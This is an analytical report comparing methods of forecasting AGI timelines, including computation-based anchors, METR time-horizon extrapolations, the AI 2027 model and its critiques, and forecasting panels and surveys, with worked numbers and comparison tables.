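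The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the least worried quarter of experienced forecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the chart. A good record on other questions doesn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never goes below 1%, even for far less likely events. Telling them apart by their scores with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

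Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument to public policy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by preventing companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they think forecasting AI milestones is more achievable than forecasting extinction.

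Their point about rare events applies only weakly to timelines, because a 1% floor makes no difference to a forecast of 8%. About two hundred resolved forecasts would be enough to distinguish a forecaster whose 8% events happen 8% of the time from one whose 8% events happen only 3% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. But two hundred comparable events are hard to find, since AGI can arrive only once, so the forecaster again has to choose a reference class.

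The argument about induction partly applies here. AGI resembles the atom bomb or the steam engine more than extinction resembles any past accident, because AGI is at least a technology that a research field is trying to build. But unlike an insurer's data, Davidson's best class has eleven successes and no recorded failures. The objection to deduction applies directly, because almost two-fifths of his central estimate comes from a version based on the computation used in evolution. He also weighted the versions by intuition, so his final number is partly a subjective probability in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

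A sceptic can therefore reject the 8% without making a logical error. But in Davidson's model, with calendar years as trials, one virtual success and a 1956 start, a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2036 requires a first-trial probability of about 1/16,000. Someone who gives that estimate must either think that a century of research had less than a 1% chance of producing AGI, or explain which part of the model is wrong or which later evidence lowers the figure.

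Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The best reply came from a reader of their essay, who asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Their partial answer in the essay is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

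Most grants restrict nobody's freedom, so a foundation can't use that answer to avoid the question of timing. If it funds a scholarship to influence how people build AGI, and the scholarship will take twenty years to produce results, the foundation is betting that AGI is more than twenty years away, even if it refuses to write down a probability.

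## How do models based on computing power and task length forecast AI?

Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know what AI systems can do, but other forecasters start from that evidence. Cotra asked how much computation a transformative system would need and when somebody could afford it. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete and how fast that length is growing. Both methods extend a trend until it reaches a threshold, and the choice of threshold is usually harder to defend than the trend.

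### From the brain to a training budget

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report starts from an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need roughly ten times as much to run, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Training such a model takes far more computation than running it, because training uses many examples. The scaling trends of 2020 implied that a model of this size would need about 10¹⁵ of them. If each example takes one second of running time, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes about 10³¹ FLOP. For skills where feedback comes only after three hours of work, each example takes about 10⁴ seconds, and the total rises to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

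Cotra did not know how slow the feedback would be, or whether this was the right way to think about training. She therefore divided 90% of her probability among six hypotheses, which she called anchors, and gave the other 10% to the possibility that all of them were too low.

| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
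| Neural network, fast feedback | A brain-sized model, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium feedback | The same, after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, slow feedback | The same, after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

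The other half of the model estimates how much computation developers can afford. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached about 1% of US GDP.

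A rough calculation shows how this leads to 2050. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Thirty years of halving prices multiply that by about 4,000, and a budget of $500 billion would then buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms improve at the same rate as hardware, that run achieves what would have taken about 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020. About half of Cotra's weighted distribution lies below that amount, so her median is about 2050. (Her full model also limits how far hardware and algorithms can improve, which matters mostly for later dates.)

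The part of the forecast about how much computing power developers can afford has held up well so far. Under the same assumptions, a $1 billion training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's training run came close, using an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about half the price.

Cotra's later revisions came mainly from the other half. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had lowered the bar because AI that could do AI researchers' work might quickly produce everything else. Much of that work is programming, which gives fast feedback, so she put more weight on the anchors that require less computing power. By November 2026 she was working at METR and thought that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they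 be?* (2026). She was describing a simple reading of that evidence, not giving a median.

### Do the anchors constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the method in December 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs, and that the requirement for AGI depends on methods nobody has discovered yet. In his view, the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same mistake in 1988, when he compared computers with the brain and expected machines to match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away when Cotra wrote, and that AI forecasters of every period have tended to put AGI about thirty years ahead. When pressed on whether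 her timelines were too long or too short, he said they were too long.

The rough numbers above partly support his objection. The lifetime anchor's 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2020, which several companies could already afford. The evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would become affordable around 2070 if hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rates. The biological anchors alone are therefore consistent with any date in a fifty-year span, and the median depends on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment.

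Karnofsky replied that he had used the report to bound the date, never to pinpoint a year. If repeating all of evolution's computation would be enough to produce transformative AI, and somebody could afford to do that within the century, then anyone who expects it to take several centuries has to explain what would still be missing. That is a reasonable answer to someone who dismisses the subject, but it is much less help to a funder choosing between a three-year grant and a twenty-year one, because the bounds are consistent with either choice.

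Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* project, liked Cotra's framework but changed its parameters to values he found more plausible, which gave a median of about 2030. On the rough numbers above, developers in 2030 could buy the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, so a median in that year implies either a training requirement ten million times lower than 10³⁶ or much faster progress. Kokotajlo argued for the lower requirement by asking people to imagine what they could build with a trillion times the computation of 2020's largest models, which he thought would be more than enough.

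People have since disputed whether Kokotajlo's intuition or the model came first. He may have judged each parameter separately and moved to 2030 because of the total, or he may have already expected AGI around 2030 and adjusted the parameters until they produced that date. The published number would be the same either way, but the framework would have influenced his forecast only in the first case. Davidson faced a similar problem when he worked backwards from a reasonable-looking probability to his inputs, although his inputs could move the 2036 figure only between 1% and 18%. Cotra's framework allows much more movement, and two careful people using it reached forecasts twenty years apart.

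### When AI does the research

Cotra assumed that algorithms improve at a fixed rate, no matter who does the research. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds drops that assumption. He kept the idea of a training requirement but added a second threshold for AI that can do only 20% of economically valuable cognitive work. His best guess was that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much effective computation as reaching the 20% threshold. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

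Between the two thresholds, AI takes over a growing share of the research that improves algorithms and chips, which speeds up that research. As a simplified example, suppose researchers divide their time evenly among ten kinds of task. If AI does two of them instantly, the researchers finish the rest in 80% of the time, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. With five tasks automated, it goes twice as fast, and with nine, ten times as fast. The remaining tasks limit the speed-up until all ten are automated. Unlike this example, Davidson's equations allow more work on one task to partly make up for less on another. They also let investment rise as AI becomes more profitable.

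Faster research brings the next threshold closer, and crossing it automates more research. A factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, would take four years to cover at one order of magnitude a year, but three if the pace doubled after two years. Davidson also estimated about three years for the whole interval. His default settings put full automation around the early 2040s, several years before Cotra's original median. He had a working version of the model by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out.

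The feedback alone does little to determine the date, because it starts only when AI can already do a useful share of research, and the training requirement still determines when that happens. The model does change the expected warning time. A funder who waits until AI is visibly doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work has about three years left, which is less than many grants need to produce results.

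### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's approach is based on task length rather than comparisons with the brain. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors proposed it to express what AI systems can do in human terms. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

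Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of ten-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a little over three hours, which is halfway between one hour and ten on a logarithmic scale. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only about half an hour, so someone who needs reliable work would quote a much smaller number for the same system.

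A time horizon of three hours means that the system can replace three hours of human labour half the time (METR 2026), not that it can work alone for three hours. METR also stresses that AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The error bars are also wide. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the task set then in use, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its horizon on the revised task set was the 320 minutes quoted earlier.

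The published doubling times depend on when the trend line starts. In 2025, Ziegler and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The shorter estimates may reflect a real acceleration, but they are also based on fewer models.

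The choice greatly affects an extrapolation. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes at its release in November 2025. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.0 | February 2027 | July 2028 |
| One working year | 8.6 | December 2027 | July 2030 |

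Errors in the starting value matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the forecasts in the table by about three and a half months at the faster rate and eight months at the slower one. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

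A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 required relatively little improvement in ability. Outside that range, the paper found a nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty, which gives more support to extrapolating from today's horizons of several hours.

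### Why the measurements fail above 16 hours

A curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, and one or two lucky runs can move it a long way. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

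That warning applied to the old task set. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgment. METR asked the models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

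Records of real work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That puts the 50% horizon for this work at roughly three hours in October, while METR had measured at least 16 hours for a model it evaluated in March. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of monitoring jobs on training runs but only 25% of coding jobs on the systems that serve models to users.

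The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats this as a reason to abandon forecasts built on METR's chart. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on the chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and that the gap has been growing. He is right that the level is too high for messy work, but OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed about the same, the task length they could handle at those lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. A forecaster could therefore accept Naam's lower starting point and still expect a steep rise.

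### The equations behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's programming about thirty times as fast and as cheaply as its engineers. The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to a constant doubling time and to a "superexponential" version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

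A computational physicist who writes as titotal took the second version apart. The doubling times form a series, 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, which adds up to 45 months even if it never ends. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. With t in months, the horizon in minutes is

15 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

| Months after the start | Horizon with steady doublings | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
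|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After the point where it reaches infinity, the formula returns meaningless numbers. More seriously, the data hardly matter before that point. Titotal noted that the 45-month limit stays the same whatever the starting horizon is. A reader tested this by running the model's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

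The threshold also matters surprisingly little. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half, a difference of a factor of eighty in working hours. With steady doublings, the coder arrives in 73 months under Lifland's threshold and 45 under Jurkovic's, a gap of 28 months. On the superexponential curve, it arrives in 37 and 29 months, a gap of less than eight. (These figures exclude the forecast's further speed-up from AI helping with research.) The choice of curve largely determined the forecast, and the original version included no uncertainty in the 10%.

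The argument given for the curve was that a person who can do a one-month project probably needs few new skills to do a two-month one, so later doublings of task length might be easier. Titotal doubted this even for people, and doubted it more for AI systems, which have many examples of short tasks to learn from but few of long ones.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes the critique had found. He agreed that the particular curve was fairly arbitrary and withdrew one argument for it. But he still considered superexponential growth plausible, with a 45% probability, and thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would remain more than 10% likely without it. He also argued that publishing a flawed model was better than publishing none, since others could see its assumptions and improve on it. He answered the charge that the authors had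 tuned the parameters to fit their intuitions by saying he had tried not to, but probably had to some extent.

That last admission matters more than the infinite curve, which could be replaced. Lifland's personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028. In an AI Futures Project update in August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth, and he was glad he had distrusted his own equations.

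### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's measurable predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August they put it at 70–90%. In the first grading, taking each prediction separately gave a higher figure, 75% or 84% depending on the kind of average. They count public attention to AI as their biggest numerical miss. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened. Publishing a scorecard like this is unusual and useful, but the people who wrote the predictions also chose the measures.

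Forecast dates from these models have moved both earlier and later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew which horizon would correspond to an automated coder and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve. titotal had raised both problems. The group preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo put this at 2 and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months until uplift reached 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in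 May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, taken from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would do so in November 2027.

A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement reassuring, but the same people had chosen the parameters for every method. They acknowledged in a footnote that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

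Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the forecast. It appeared on 5 November, after METR researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress since October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which is an early stage of the feedback that Davidson had modelled.

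Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since it accounted for about 80% of an increase of 0.9. In August, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They now all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Once it did, a company would do better using only AI researchers than using the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

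Their methods gave dates more than a year apart. Simple extrapolation of the recent pace gave July or September 2027, and self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7, the median was February 2027, three months away. Adding their estimate for May 2026 made the result later. They could not confidently explain why the model had not predicted the jump, and warned that the hurried post might contain errors.

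When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation is worth checking too. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If it were 1.3, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.24, close to the 1.2 that the forecasters used for May, and most of the surprise would disappear. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also noted that the effect could be larger than its figure if AI takes over more research tasks. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

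Other forecasters took the report seriously without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and complained that people were correcting for evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Mother Jones reported that Cotra called for far more concrete and higher-quality evidence. That seems right, since the forecast can move by a year or more on one partly hidden measurement. Still, a redacted report is evidence, and the 2021 models had nothing like it.

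### Comparing the models

The dates below are for different events. Cotra's milestone requires much faster economic growth, and the METR extrapolation covers only software tasks at a 50% success rate. An automated coder could exist years before AI can do other kinds of work. The AI Futures forecasts made since August 2026 also assume that neither governments nor companies hold development back, so a deliberate pause would delay the milestone without proving the forecasts wrong.

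The closest match to Davidson's AGI is what Lifland and colleagues call top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This definition sets a slightly higher standard of ability than Davidson's but doesn't include the condition on cost. Lifland and colleagues gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, whereas Davidson's method, updated to the end of 2026, gives AGI about a 3% chance of arriving by 2036.

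| Forecast | Target event | Date of statement | Median, or chance by a given year | Input that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, semi-informative priors | AGI | March 2021 | 8% by 2036 | First-trial probability |
| Cotra, biological anchors | Transformative AI | 2020 | About 2050; 15% by 2036 | Computation needed for training |
| Cotra, revised | Transformative AI, with a lower bar in mind | 2022 | About 2040; 35% by 2036 | Weight on the cheaper anchors |
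| Davidson, compute-centric model | AI that can do all human cognitive work | 2023 | Around the early 2040s | Computation needed for training, then the automation of research |
| Extrapolation of METR's trend, calculated above | 50% horizon of one working year on software tasks | Data from January 2026 | December 2027 or July 2030 | Doubling time |
| *AI 2027* timelines model | Superhuman coder | 2025 | December 2028 from the model; 2030 for Lifland | Shape of the horizon curve |
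| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecast | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Growth in time horizons |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably during 2027 | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | The same estimate, and how fast automated research feeds back |

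## What do forecasting panels say, and how accurate have they been?

A forecasting panel collects probabilities from many people and summarises them. Unlike a model, it doesn't show how a date follows from a set of assumptions, because each participant may reason differently. But participants can use any evidence they like, and the organisers can later compare the short-range forecasts with what happened.

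The result also depends on whom the organisers invite, how they word the questions and how they combine the answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is almost 18%. The panels below mostly report medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect.

A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, so nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until 2050. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81, so lower scores are better.

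### The tournament of 2022

The best-documented panel is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor took their extinction figures from it. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their arguments, and had incentives to be accurate and to move others' forecasts in the right direction.

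One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
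|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

The samples are much smaller than the tournament's. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, along with 12 to 15 experts, only five of whom specialised in AI.

The answers also depended on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, less than the 20.5% for Bostrom agreeing by 2050 that AGI exists. The survey had more respondents and set a higher bar, requiring cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as much. Those differences can't explain the forecasts for economic growth. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that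 it would do so before 2100. The experts gave 16% and 10%. Some participants must have given the longer period a lower chance, even though it includes the shorter one.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the right answers would not be known soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. People may also have honestly disagreed about how far to update on the same facts.

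The panel also drew on the earlier reports, so it was not an independent check on them. One team's summary of its arguments quoted Karnofsky's forecasts and Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036, and other arguments relied on Cotra and Metaculus.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI on all four measures below. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

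| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability of all four occurring, which is about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of about 65. The true factor is much smaller because all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have been wrong about all four.

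Other panels had made the same mistake about MATH and MMLU. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the first set of forecasts, which its author commissioned through the prediction company Hypermind, put the scores AI reached at the far end of the expected range. The author admits to underestimating progress too.

The tournament's forecasts of spending were further off. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 as $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. Their forecasts implied that spending would then double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. If Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 is right, spending passed that level about 25 years early. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025, made two years before the superforecasters' forecasts,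 was too high by a factor of two.

Many participants started from the costs they knew about and multiplied them by a modest factor. Teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that growth could not continue for long, and that large companies were cutting costs. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussion, so persuasion seems to have made their forecasts worse. Participants were also too confident. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, neither group's 90% interval for spending growth overlaps the 80% interval that Epoch AI based on the historical trend.

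This error has a large effect on timelines. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians for spending, hardware prices and algorithms into Cotra's model and left its estimate of the computation required unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower spending growth contributed more to the delay than any other input.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The whole group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's and may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The institute cautions that many of the questions suited such algorithms, because they concerned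 unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Panels sometimes overestimate technological progress, which counts against moving all their dates earlier. In the climate questions, for example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### The panel of 2025 and 2026

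The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this design can help distinguish changes of mind from random variation between surveys.

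In a wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the institute's post describes a stricter standard, the top human performance. Davidson allowed no extra cost, but he compared AI with any human, without fixing a percentile.

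In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The panel's even-odds date for AGI is roughly the late 2050s rather than 2050, because the panel's dates leave out the 20% chance that panellists don't reach agreement this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions. The panel still expects much faster progress than Davidson's method implies, which gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2100.

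In the same wave, the institute asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. Most of the growth that forecasters expected over eight months had therefore appeared less than three weeks after the survey opened.

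Experts also gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at 196.5 days per doubling, which is METR's estimate for the 50% horizon over the whole series since 2019, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by early 2027, before either group's median date.

Over nine months, the panel's expectations of AI rose slightly. Participants rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

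Individual forecasts also differed widely from these medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Nearly all the forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

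### A percentage of what?

The panel's first report contained an error that shows how much a question's wording can matter. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each as the best match. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

The report's figure of 23% for rapid progress was the average forecast of the share of panellists who will choose rapid progress in 2030, which is different from the probability that most of them will choose it. A forecaster who is certain that 23% will choose rapid progress and the rest something slower would answer 23%, but see no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Another forecaster, who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, would give the same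 answer.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out the error, titotal explained it in more detail, and the institute corrected its report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The critic also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI by the end of 2030, leaving sceptics no suitable option, a problem that correcting the report's language could not fix.

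The 2026 AGI question avoids the first problem because panellists directly estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. Their answers still combine a forecast about technology with one about opinion. If panellists raise their standards as AI improves, they might not agree until years after a system has met the written definition.

### Researchers and the crowd

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people than forecasting panels do, but usually involve no discussion or scoring. AI Impacts has run several. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They estimated that, if science continued undisrupted, the chance that unaided machines could do every task better than people was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

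Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, which is 69 years after their date for machines doing every task better than people. It is hard to see which occupation would remain out of reach for that long. A funder could quote only the earlier date to justify urgency, or only the later one to justify patience.

Metaculus aggregates forecasts from volunteers, who can revise them at any time. It has a question on "weakly general" AI and another, with stricter criteria, on the first general AI system.

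| Source | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines better at every task | 2061 (survey of 2016), 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| AI researchers | All occupations automatable | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 (October 2022) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2040 (October 2022) | October 2032 (July 2026) |

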